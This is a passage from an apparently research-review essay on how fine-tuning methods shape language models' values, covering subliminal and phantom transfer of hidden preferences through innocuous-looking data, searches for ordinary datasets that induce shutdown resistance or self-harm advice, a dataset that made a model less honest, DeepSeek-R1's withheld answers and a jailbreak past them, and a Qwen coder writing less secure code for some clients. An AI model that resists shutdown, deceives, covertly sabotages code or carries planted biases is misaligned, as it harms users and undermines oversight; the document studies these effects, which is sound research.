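There is a mathematical reason to expect this from DPO. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what a model would do if DPO, or the classic method with a reward model, reached its optimum. For two possible answers, their result amounts to:

final odds = starting odds × (share preferring the first / share preferring the second)^(1/β)

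β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 4^10, or about a million. A model that began with no preference would then give the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 60–40 majority multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58.

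Liu and colleagues also set β to 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum, which may be why their models didn't side with the majority every time. The formula may also explain why the models were so confident after training on an even mixture. The 25 versions of a question can't split evenly between two answers, and DPO can turn a small accidental majority into a firm preference.

Developers sometimes want a model to side with the majority. In the HH-RLHF preference data, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that is probably random error, which this helps to remove. But the method treats disagreements about values the same way as mistakes. Slocum and colleagues propose replacing β with two settings, one for closeness to the starting model and one for the variety of answers. This variant can in principle reproduce the proportions in the data, but they found that quality suffered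 when they pushed it that far.

Dierking and colleagues tested the classic method on preference data in which simulated annotators disagreed about Hofstede's dimensions. Under the strongest training, Llama 3.1 took the majority's side on 93% of new questions after a 75–25 split, about the same as after unanimous labels (92%), and on 70% after a 55–45 split. Much of this happened in the reward model, which preferred the majority's answer on almost every question after training on the 75–25 data. Under the weakest training, the model hardly moved, taking the majority's side on 58% of questions after the 75–25 split, 52% after unanimous labels and 47% after the 55–45 split. The strongest training also did some damage, since models trained this way on unanimous labels put only 41% of their probability on the two answer letters.

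The model hadn't trained on these questions. Liu and colleagues found little or no exaggeration when they tested their own models on questions outside the training data. One likely reason is that all the training questions in each run concerned a single dimension, such as individualism, whereas a party's positions on guns, science and family life have less in common.

### Reasoning first

The exaggeration disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning leading to each example's answer. During GRPO, the models wrote their own reasoning. Agreement with group 1 still rose with its share of the examples but no longer exceeded that share, even on the training examples themselves. On questions the training didn't cover, the mixture had less effect than without reasoning.

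After reasoning, the models were almost certain of their answers. Perhaps a model that could give either of two answers starts reasoning in favor of one and then gives that answer. If its reasoning favored group 1 on about 70% of questions and group 2 on the rest, it would reproduce a 70–30 mixture much as random drawing does. The team didn't test this explanation.

### Opinions or option numbers?

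A check near the end of the paper raises a more serious doubt, because it suggests that on covered questions the models learned to answer with a particular number more than to favour the opinion it stood for. In training, the options for each question always came in the same order, and the model answered with a number. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order in testing, the results mostly reversed too, with models trained on more Democratic answers now giving fewer of them.

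Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, for some sequences by a lot. Rewording the instruction changed the effect much less. The paper counts its prompt checks as evidence that the exaggeration is robust, but it is robust only to changes in wording, not to changes in order.

Ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the three models were also sensitive to the order of the options. When the options were reversed, they chose a different answer from the one they gave under other formats about half the time. The problem therefore isn't limited to this training, but it means "value preference" overstates what the experiment changed. The experiments on written answers are a better guide to how a chatbot will discuss immigration.

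Results on tests of social bias call for the same caution. The mixture had little effect on the results of two standard tests of stereotyping. It changed the results of a third, in which the model makes yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, genders and races, but not in a consistent direction.

### What further training could undo

The team also trained models on one mixture and then tried to reverse the resulting preference by training them on another. In this table, the starting model is a version of Llama trained with SFT on only one party's answers. Each figure is the smallest share of the other party's answers in the second mixture that made the model clearly favour that other party on covered questions.

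| Second stage | From Republican to Democratic | From Democratic to Republican |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 60% |
| DPO | 80% | 70% |
| GRPO | Not even 100% | Not even 100% |

A second round of SFT therefore erased the effect of the first. A roughly even mixture was enough to restore equal agreement, however one-sided the model had been. DPO preserved more of the old preference, so offsetting it took more than a simple majority of opposing opinions in the new data.

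GRPO did not shift the Republican model at all, and moved the Democratic one only as far as neutral. This is probably because GRPO trains a model on differences in score between its own answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers are Republican and the target is Democratic, they all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing.

In the longest sequences, which combined DPO and GRPO, some models never reached equal agreement, even when the last stage used only the other party's answers. With GRPO last, this happened to four of the eleven Llama starting models, five of the eleven Qwen models and eight of the eleven OLMo models. With DPO last, it happened to three Llama models, seven Qwen models and no OLMo models. DPO had left the models confident, so GRPO had few differing answers to learn from, which may again explain the result.

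SFT also used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO and GRPO, so larger steps may partly explain why it could erase a preference. Either way, these preferences were hard to remove with some methods but not others, so this isn't evidence of entanglement in the weights.

A reversed preference was less stable than an original one. When the team undid half of the last stage's change to the weights, only about 2% of answers switched to the other group in models that had kept their first preference, compared with 32% to 38% in models that had become neutral or reversed their preference. This is partly expected, since undoing a reversal brings back what came before. But it means that two models that give the same survey answers can respond quite differently to the next round of training.

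Dierking and colleagues also tried to reverse a model's existing preference. On Pew questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, the model already gave the liberal answer 82% of the time. They fine-tuned one copy on the liberal answers to 345 questions and another on the conservative answers. On new questions, the copies gave the answer matching their training 93% of the time on average. The conservative copy must therefore have given the conservative answer at least 86% of the time, even if the liberal copy always gave the liberal one.

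### Abilities under different mixtures

Scores on eight standard tests of ability, including school mathematics, science, common sense and following instructions, didn't change systematically with the opinion mixture. This is the result that bears most directly on entanglement. These are the percentages for SFT alone on MMLU and GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, with the standard deviation across the eleven mixtures after the ±.

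| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8 | 61.7 ± 1.4 | 49.7 | 39.8 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 77.1 ± 0.5 | 83.0 | 83.4 ± 0.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.5 | 61.8 ± 0.8 | 68.8 | 65.5 ± 0.6 |

Changing the training examples from all Republican to all Democratic raised Llama's agreement with Democrats on covered questions from 0.00 to 0.98, with only small and irregular differences in ability. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs one side's political answers to do well at mathematics or science, at least for two groups within one country.

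The training itself lowered Llama's GSM8K score by about ten points, and most of the models did worse on MMLU. This may be because the examples had one-number answers, and thousands of those are poor practice for solving a problem in steps. After SFT on examples with reasoning, Llama scored 48.1% on GSM8K, close to where it began. But one of the longer sequences with reasoning examples cut its MMLU score to 52.5%.

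The experiment had no control group trained on the same amount of neutral material, so it can't show whether teaching a model opinions reduces its ability more than teaching it something else. It does show that the loss of ability was about the same whichever side's opinions the model learned. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on left-wing, right-wing or balanced economic material also all scored within a point of the original's 94.6% on GSM8K.

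## Values passed on by data that do not mention them

A demanding test of whether values transfer by copying requires a teacher model with known leanings and a set of its answers that express no opinion. The models trained on survey answers in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* are useful teachers because the researchers knew which way each one leaned.

### Ordinary tasks, partisan teachers

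For each pair of groups and each training sequence, Liu and colleagues chose two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that leaned in opposite directions. After SFT alone, for example, the two party teachers had Democratic agreement scores of 0.72 and 0.26. Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard datasets:

- WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two numbered options completes a sentence;
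- MMLU, where it chooses a lettered answer to a knowledge question;
- GSM8K, where it writes out the solution to a school mathematics problem.

The students were small models from three families: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 1B. Each learned from one teacher's answers to one dataset, without seeing any survey questions, and then took the survey. The result is a preference gap:

preference gap = agreement with group 1 after learning from the teacher that favours group 1 − agreement with group 1 after learning from the teacher that favours group 2

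Both students in a pair start as the same model, so any lean they already had cancels out. If the teachers' preferences didn't pass to the students, the average gap should be about zero. These are the average gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
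| OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

"Covered" again means the questions used to train the teachers. The students picked up 2% to 9% of the teachers' gap on the covered questions and 3% to 13% on the others. On the 100 covered questions about party, a gap of 3.6 points is about four answers.

The design gives 135 pairs of students. When these pairs were sorted by training sequence, pair of groups, student model or dataset, the average gap was positive in every category. This is a weaker result than 135 positive gaps, and the four sets of averages don't count as separate confirmations because they all use the same 135 pairs.

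Chance could easily produce a gap of this size in a single pair. When Liu and colleagues retrained their opinion models with different random seeds, the agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points. Those models were larger and had learned directly from survey answers, so the students' scores may vary less or more. The consistent direction of the averages is fairly good evidence that something passed from teacher to student, but the effect was small.

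### Why the mathematics problems matter most

WinoGrande is the weakest of the three tests because its answers are option numbers, as in the teachers' opinion training. That training had strongly biased the teachers toward particular numbers. They answered "1" on 13% to 95% of the WinoGrande questions, although "1" was correct for 51%, and paired teachers differed by as much as 65 points. A student trained on these answers could learn to favour a number and then choose it in the survey. Reversing the order of the survey options had already shown that the opinion-trained models relied heavily on option numbers.

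MMLU answers are letters, and the teachers chose each letter about equally often. But MMLU includes moral and political subjects, so some answers may express a view. Two students trained on the same MMLU questions can differ only because their teachers answered some of them differently. Checking which subjects those questions came from would show whether the "task" data were free of opinions.

GSM8K has neither problem, because its questions are about things like prices and distances, and the teacher writes a solution instead of choosing an option. The average gap was still positive for students trained on it, which is the best evidence in this experiment that values can pass through unrelated material. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the solutions are full of numbers and students also answer the survey with a number. Asking them the same survey questions with the options reversed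 would show whether they had learned an opinion or a tendency to give certain numbers.

The experiment is also an odd test of copying capability from teacher to student, because the students didn't gain much. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 25.2% to 28.8% for the Llama student, but fell from 31.5% to 23.2% for OLMo and from 68.9% to 29.6% for Qwen. Qwen started well above its teachers' average of 40.9%. Liu and colleagues note that the teachers were post-trained only on opinion data. The students therefore picked up a little of their teachers' preferences, but often no useful skill.

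### A preference carried by number sequences

Cloud and colleagues had reported a stranger version of this effect in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. A model with a particular preference wrote sequences of numbers, and another model trained on the numbers acquired the preference. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment using the original code. It has four steps:

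1. A system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as owls, and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 sequences of numbers, adding up to ten numbers between 0 and 999 to each.
3. The researchers discard badly formatted sequences and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on these sequences, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal.

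A control student learns from sequences that the same model wrote without the special prompt. Any difference between the two students should therefore come from the teacher's preference and not from training on numbers.

The student picked up the preference for several animals, and the effect was stronger for politicians. In the strongest case, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Van der Weijden and colleagues measured which name the student gave, not its views on taxes or immigration. A favourite politician is closer to a value than a favourite animal is, but it doesn't show what the student's wider values are.

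The effect was also inconsistent. Ministral 8B, a French model, showed almost no effect. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers that favored them. In the animal experiments, the share of Qwen's answers that named only an animal, as asked, fell from about 99% to about 50%, so the training had disrupted more than the model's animal preferences.

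A simple classifier trained for the task could barely tell the number sequences of a panda-loving teacher from the control sequences, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who inspected such data would have little reason to suspect that it carried a preference.

A student may also acquire a preference close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers:

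gain = average of log(probability after training / probability before training)

A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75%), some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. In 508 of the 900 (56%), an answer that gained more came from the same family of colours, region or group of animals as the teacher's. If cultural values behave the same way, checking a student only for the teacher's exact view could miss a shift towards a related one. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only simple preferences.

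### Why teacher and student usually have to match

Subliminal learning works most reliably when the teacher and student start as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to those activations to change the model's behaviour, for example by making it favour cats.

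They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

teacher vector = average activations with the cat prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

student vector = average activations after training − average activations before training

If telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding a vector to its activations, then the teacher generates its numbers with its activations shifted along that vector. A student that starts as the same model can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations the same way. The shift then also affects its answers about animals, even though the training data never mentioned them.

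Several tests support this account. During training, the student's activations moved steadily towards the teacher vector, while those of a control student barely did. Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, and the resulting data passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without any cat prompt, the data did pass on the preference. Cancelling a trained student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the behaviour.

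The account also predicts which preferences will pass. Adding the teacher vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to Qwen didn't make it name the animal, and none of these preferences passed through numbers either.

Adding a vector to a model has some effects that depend on the vector's meaning and others that depend on how that particular model happens to represent things. Filtering the data removes mentions of cats but leaves effects of the second kind in the numbers. A copy of the same model can learn the vector from these effects, but another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't move it towards cats. When Blank and colleagues used vectors from OLMo to help predict numbers written by Qwen, the predictions got worse.

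The student vector reproduced only part of Qwen's new preference for cats, so some of the effect remains unexplained. The preference passed to the student only when the researchers trained a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights in three models, the preference didn't rise above its original level. The effect therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that would make a set of number sequences most probable. With data from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 searches found a prompt that named the right animal. The method could find the preference even in data that had no effect on a student model trained in the usual way. Changing the training method, for example by updating only the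 part of the model that turns tokens into numbers, produced the effect in models that had not shown it before. Data that fail to pass on a preference under one training method may therefore still contain it.

### How a lean could cross between families

The influence of Llama teachers on Qwen and OLMo students is puzzling if subliminal learning depends on one model's internals. The OLMo student even had a larger gap than the Llama student on covered questions.

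One possible explanation is that text carries faint traces of meaning that any model can use, while bare numbers don't. Draganov and colleagues had biased teacher models write short answers to general questions, then removed every answer that mentioned the subject of the bias. The bias still passed between model families such as Gemma and GPT, an effect they called phantom transfer. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for what the filters had missed. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset.

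The averages pointed towards the hidden subject. For a GPT-4.1 teacher biased towards Catholicism, the nearest words included "compassion", "dignity" and "morals". For one biased towards the United Kingdom, they included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method's best score for identifying the bias was 0.83 when Jürß and Liò could compare the data with an unbiased version of the same teacher, and 0.46 when they couldn't. No single answer had to look suspicious, because the bias appeared as a slight shift across thousands of answers. The method can detect the subject of the bias, but not whether the teacher was for or against it.

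This could explain some of the transfer through MMLU and perhaps GSM8K. A teacher trained on one party's answers might choose slightly different answers to MMLU's ethics questions or word its GSM8K solutions slightly differently, though it is harder to see how solutions to arithmetic problems could convey a political leaning. For WinoGrande, a simpler explanation is that the teacher favours certain option numbers, a habit that a student from any model family can copy.

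The difference in effect size may also matter. Tests of subliminal learning are usually designed to detect a large rise in one answer, and could miss a shift of two or three points. Averaging gaps over dozens of student pairs makes small effects easier to detect. So the two sets of results don't clearly contradict each other. A strong effect may need a shared starting model, while a weak one can pass between model families through several routes. Nobody has yet shown which of these routes the political preferences took.

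### Copying the skill without the preference

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether a preference comes along with a skill, because its student models did improve at mathematics. Teacher models with a preference for an animal wrote solutions to GSM8K problems. The researchers removed solutions that were wrong or mentioned the animal, then trained five small models on the rest. Each student's teacher was a copy of the same model.

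They also tried a way of preventing the transfer, which adds a penalty to the training:

loss = error in predicting the teacher's solutions + λ × distance from the original model's predictions

The setting λ was 1 during the first of three passes through the data, and then fell steadily to zero. This kept the student close to its original behaviour early on and left it freer to learn later. These are the average changes across the five models, in percentage points:

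| Training | Probability of naming the teacher's animal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions from a teacher with no special preference | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Solutions from an animal-loving teacher | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| The same solutions, with the penalty | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, the five models picked up a little of the teacher's preference along with the skill, which supports the idea that copying tends to transfer preferences. Most of the average increase came from Gemma 3 4B, which became 13.3 points more likely to name the teacher's animal. None of the other four models changed by more than about 1.1 points.

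The penalty's results are evidence against the stricter claim that a model can't learn the skill without the preference. The penalty removed about three-quarters of the unwanted change with little average loss in mathematics. However, Llama 3 8B gained only 27.5 points with the penalty, compared with 34.8 without it. It is probably also easier to avoid copying a favourite animal than an outlook that affects how a teacher reasons about many subjects.

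### Old names for birds

Training data can also change a model's outlook without a biased teacher. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a December 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. The model then took on a nineteenth-century persona on subjects other than birds. The same project tried other narrow datasets, including one of city names, and its side effects included a pro-Israel slant.

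Old bird names carry more information than a teacher model's number sequences do, because they suggest when the writer lived, even though they express no view about women, empire or religion. The model had already learned that century's outlook from older books in pretraining, so training on the list of birds only had to make that outlook the default.

The change still spread surprisingly far, given that the model could have learned only to use old names for birds. One theory is that fine-tuning selects among the personas a model acquired in pretraining. A nineteenth-century writer would use the old names, so becoming more like that writer makes the training answers more likely, but it also changes the model's answers to other questions, such as what year it is. Ye and colleagues list two rival explanations, that this is ordinary learning from the data or that it follows from the geometry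 of the model's activations. They argue that there have been too few examples to decide between the theories.

More systematic evidence that behaviour spreads in this way comes from present-day personas. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or excessively flattering answers about one subject and tested them on others. The rates in the two subjects approximately followed one line:

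Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of home-repair questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the home-repair rate should rise to about 31%.

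For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models from different families. Flattery spread almost completely, with similar rates in the training subject and the new ones. Unsafe advice usually spread less, and predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test historical or cultural personas, and their training answers displayed the behaviour openly, so their results are evidence about how far an outlook spreads, not about how bird names trigger it.

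Ye and colleagues had programs search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. The programs found 6,575, covering eight behaviours such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. Many of the datasets also worked on models of other families and sizes, although the search had used only one small Qwen model. The count doesn't measure how often this happens by accident, since the programs were looking for such cases, and a dataset could qualify by increasing the behaviour only modestly.

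The paper cites a report by Anthropic that a dataset for teaching business skills unintentionally made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which the company discovered after releasing the model. Reading the data does not reliably reveal such effects. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who examined 64 of the datasets correctly identified a behaviour that the data caused. A language model was correct in 86% of trials, and guessing would have been correct in half.

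## Changing a model's values and keeping its abilities

Developers also change models' values on purpose. Their attempts are the most direct test of whether values and abilities are entangled in the weights. If they are, changing a model's values should damage its abilities too.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives a reason to expect some damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though many people think of it as a removable filter on a neutral core. Lin therefore recommends checking for lost abilities and shifted values afterward. The premise about shared weights is right, but only tests before and after fine-tuning can show how large the damage is.

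Some chatbots also have a removable filter. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes two likely layers of control in Chinese products: training that aligns the model with "core socialist values", and a keyword filter that makes users restart the conversation when a banned term appears. Switching off the keyword filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't test whether the model's values are entangled with its abilities.

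### Eighty examples for GPT-3

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) described an early attempt at OpenAI to change a model's values. They wrote down positions on eight sensitive subjects, such as health, injustice and terrorism. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy were on broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", were on subjects the model had handled badly.

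Researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on 80 answers that expressed chosen positions. Raters who didn't know which model had written an answer scored how well it fitted the chosen position, from 1 to 5. For the largest model, fine-tuning raised the average score from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model had generalized beyond the answers it was trained on.

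Solaiman and Dennison also gave the largest model 18 tests of ability before and after changing its values. They report in their summary that 12 scores stayed within one percentage point of the original, but only 11 of the scores they print did. Of the 18 scores, 11 fell, six rose and one stayed the same. The biggest fall was in six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6%, while the score on trivia questions rose from 72.9% to 74.3%.

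This is good evidence that a small change to a model's values can leave its abilities mostly intact. However, 13 of the 18 tests were arithmetic. The positions also already had plenty of support in web text, and Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model drew on such text from its pretraining. They warn that the method may work less well for cultures with little text.

### A test of Sri Lankan values

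Sri Lanka is a harder case because most models have seen little text in Sinhala, its main language. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 volunteers online and kept the 40 values that more than half of them endorsed. They used GPT-5 mini to turn Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 short scenarios, each with an explanation of how the scenario supports one of the values. They then trained three base models on 120,000 of these in English and Sinhala, mixed with 50,000 general examples in Sinhala.

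The test has 1,000 questions in each language. Each question gives two statements, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. An answer is "unusable" if it names none of the four options.

| Model and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights | 61.0% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
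| Qwen3.5 4B, small added set of weights | 61.0% | 79.0% | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, small added set of weights | 64.5% | 73.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B, small added set of weights | 73.4% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Much of the improvement came from better formatting. Among usable answers, the 9B model was right about 75% of the time both before and after training. The 4B model's accuracy rose from about 75% to 86% when the team trained all its weights. Some of that gain could come from the general Sinhala examples, but the team reports no model trained on those alone, which would test this.

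It is also doubtful that the test measures values at all. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without any of this training, and Muthugala and colleagues note that many of the 40 values overlap with widely shared ones. A test on which a strong general model scores this high is closer to a test of ability than to a survey of default answers.

Aya-Expanse's fall of more than 16 points could be the damage expected if values and abilities are entangled, but the same trained model did best at writing explanations in English, the task it had practised. Muthugala and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch between that task and the test, and to training settings that didn't suit the model. The training data only included explanations in which a situation supported a value, which is poor practice for deciding that neither of two statements is justifiable. The researchers leave the effect on general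 instruction-following to future work, so the study can't show whether the training weakened other skills.

### Closer to Americans, further from the Chinese

Training a model towards one population can also move it away from another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* compared models with 63 groups of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education. The question was how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. The researchers asked it 100 times for each group and measured the misfit:

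misfit = (1/9) × Σ |share of people answering k or lower − share of model answers at k or lower|

The sum runs over k from 1 to 9. If everyone in a group answers 10 and the model always answers 5, the two shares differ by 1 at each k from 5 to 9, so the misfit is 5/9, or about 0.56.

Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on five American groups. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, while 90% of Bielik's answers for them were 5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,180 answers the five groups had given to other questions, excluding any about religion. Training took under 15 minutes on a single chip. The average misfit for these groups then fell by 16.8%, and the fit improved for all five.

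Since the model never trained on questions about religion, it can't have memorised the answers. But the groups it fit worst were now all elderly Chinese people, and the researchers conclude that the training moved the bias instead of removing it. They retested the model only on the question about God, so the experiment gives no evidence about mathematics or coding. For evidence about such abilities, they cite earlier work in which training a model on principles gathered from the public reduced its social biases and left its MMLU score within 0.1% of the original.

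### The same answer for fourteen countries

The cost may instead be a narrower range of views. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then told the models to answer 31 questions as other respondents, 80 per country, described by country, region, age, sex, class, education and marital status. For questions with ordered options, the match between two answers is:

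match = 1 − |difference between the answers| / (number of options − 1)

For other questions, the match is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they aren't. *Alignment* is the average match between the model's answers and those of the real people it was imitating. *Diversity* is 1 minus the average match between the model's own answers for people from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

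Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But their diversity scores, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11, while the real respondents scored 37.9. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma 2 trained without the American and Australian answers scored 0.5, meaning it gave almost the same answers whoever it was supposed to be.

The scoring partly explains this trade-off. Suppose 60% of a population choose A and 40% choose B. A model that always answers A matches 60% of people, while one that draws its answers in the right proportions matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A model therefore gets a higher alignment score if it drops the minority view whenever it can't tell from the description who holds it. The tuned models did this, choosing the most common human answer more often than people do.

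Still, the models began with some ability to tell the 14 countries apart, and most of it disappeared from their answers, so more than their default values changed. Zhang and colleagues think fine-tuning narrows the range of internal activity that models use to represent different cultures. The loss may be reversible, since Dierking and colleagues restored a similar skill with a little extra training.

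### What DeepSeek-R1 withholds

Political restrictions in Chinese models offer another test, because several companies have tried to remove them. The best-known case is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released with downloadable weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 withheld answers even when people ran it on their own computers, with no outside filter.

They collected 10,030 English prompts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, that R1 wouldn't answer properly but that three other models didn't treat as harmful. The second condition matters because many prompts in an existing set of 1,156 on sensitive Chinese subjects were unsafe for other reasons, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high also withheld an answer to about 83% of the set.

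R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step on these prompts. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock statement in favour of the Chinese government. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it said that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. It openly refused only 2.7% of the prompts, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of these cases. Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts on which R1 withheld an answer, so the percentages don't show how often it does this in general.

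This explains an apparent conflict with *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which tested the model with 1,200 questions based on Chinese news. Propaganda was most common in simplified Chinese and nearly absent in English. R1 can give stock answers to thousands of selected English prompts and still answer most English questions without them.

R1 could still discuss these subjects, too. Naseh and colleagues found a jailbreak, a way past a model's restrictions, that worked on about 98% of their samples. The restriction controlled what R1 said by default, and the jailbreak brought out answers it didn't normally give, much as a prompt that names Jordan does.

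### How much Chinese models differ

Chinese models answer political questions differently from one another, which they shouldn't if Chinese text or Chinese rules fixed a model's politics. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested Chinese and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited the United Nations and human rights groups. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but many of their answers endorsed official positions. Some American models occasionally repeated official Chinese positions too.

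The same model could also give different answers in different settings. Most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, as Waight and colleagues had found, and the differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models. Models were generally less favourable to China when told that a company in the United States was using them, and running Chinese models inside software for coding agents apparently had the same effect. Requiring a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more about which answer they were expected to give.

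These differences suggest that a Chinese model doesn't need a political lean to be capable, but they don't show how removing the lean from one model would affect its ability.

### Answering, agreeing and acting

Modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen are a closer test. Willison (2024) reported that some retrained versions of Qwen 2 showed little or no sign of the original's restrictions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a news report by anoni.net, describes two newer attempts, using figures from the companies that made the changes.

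The company Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and tested the original and edited versions in Chinese on 113 sensitive political questions. A language model judged 98 of the original's answers (86.7%) and 4 of the edited version's (3.5%) to be censored. This shows that the edited model answers the questions, but Interpretic warns that it doesn't show the answers are right. The company hasn't published a paper or code, or said which model judged the answers.

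A model that stops refusing to answer can still repeat the official line. In *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), Axios said that early reports about DeepSeek concerned what it wouldn't discuss, while later ones concerned the views it subtly promoted. A second company, Hirundo, gave Qwen3-Coder-30B extra training meant to make it forget specific behaviour. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the combined share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. But such changes may not hold in every case. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China but could still show the original lean.

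Hirundo also tested the model on a task that didn't ask for its opinion. It had the original Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. When the client was an American defence contractor, 70% of the programs had a weakness that a standard attack could exploit, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. When the client was a Hong Kong pro-democracy group, nearly half of the programs let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

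After the retraining, these gaps were no longer statistically significant, though the American contractor and the neutral client still differed in one other comparison. On ten other programming tasks, the model produced about the same shares of working and insecure programs as before. So the retraining changed both what the model said about politics and how it treated clients, with little sign of damage to its coding.

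That counts against entanglement, but the test of behavior was narrow. Hirundo used only one task, the one with the clearest gap in a small sample of 11, and chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. Hirundo can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. The gap might not reflect a political value, since the model could have learned to associate certain kinds of client with certain kinds of code.

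### When moral judgement gets in the way

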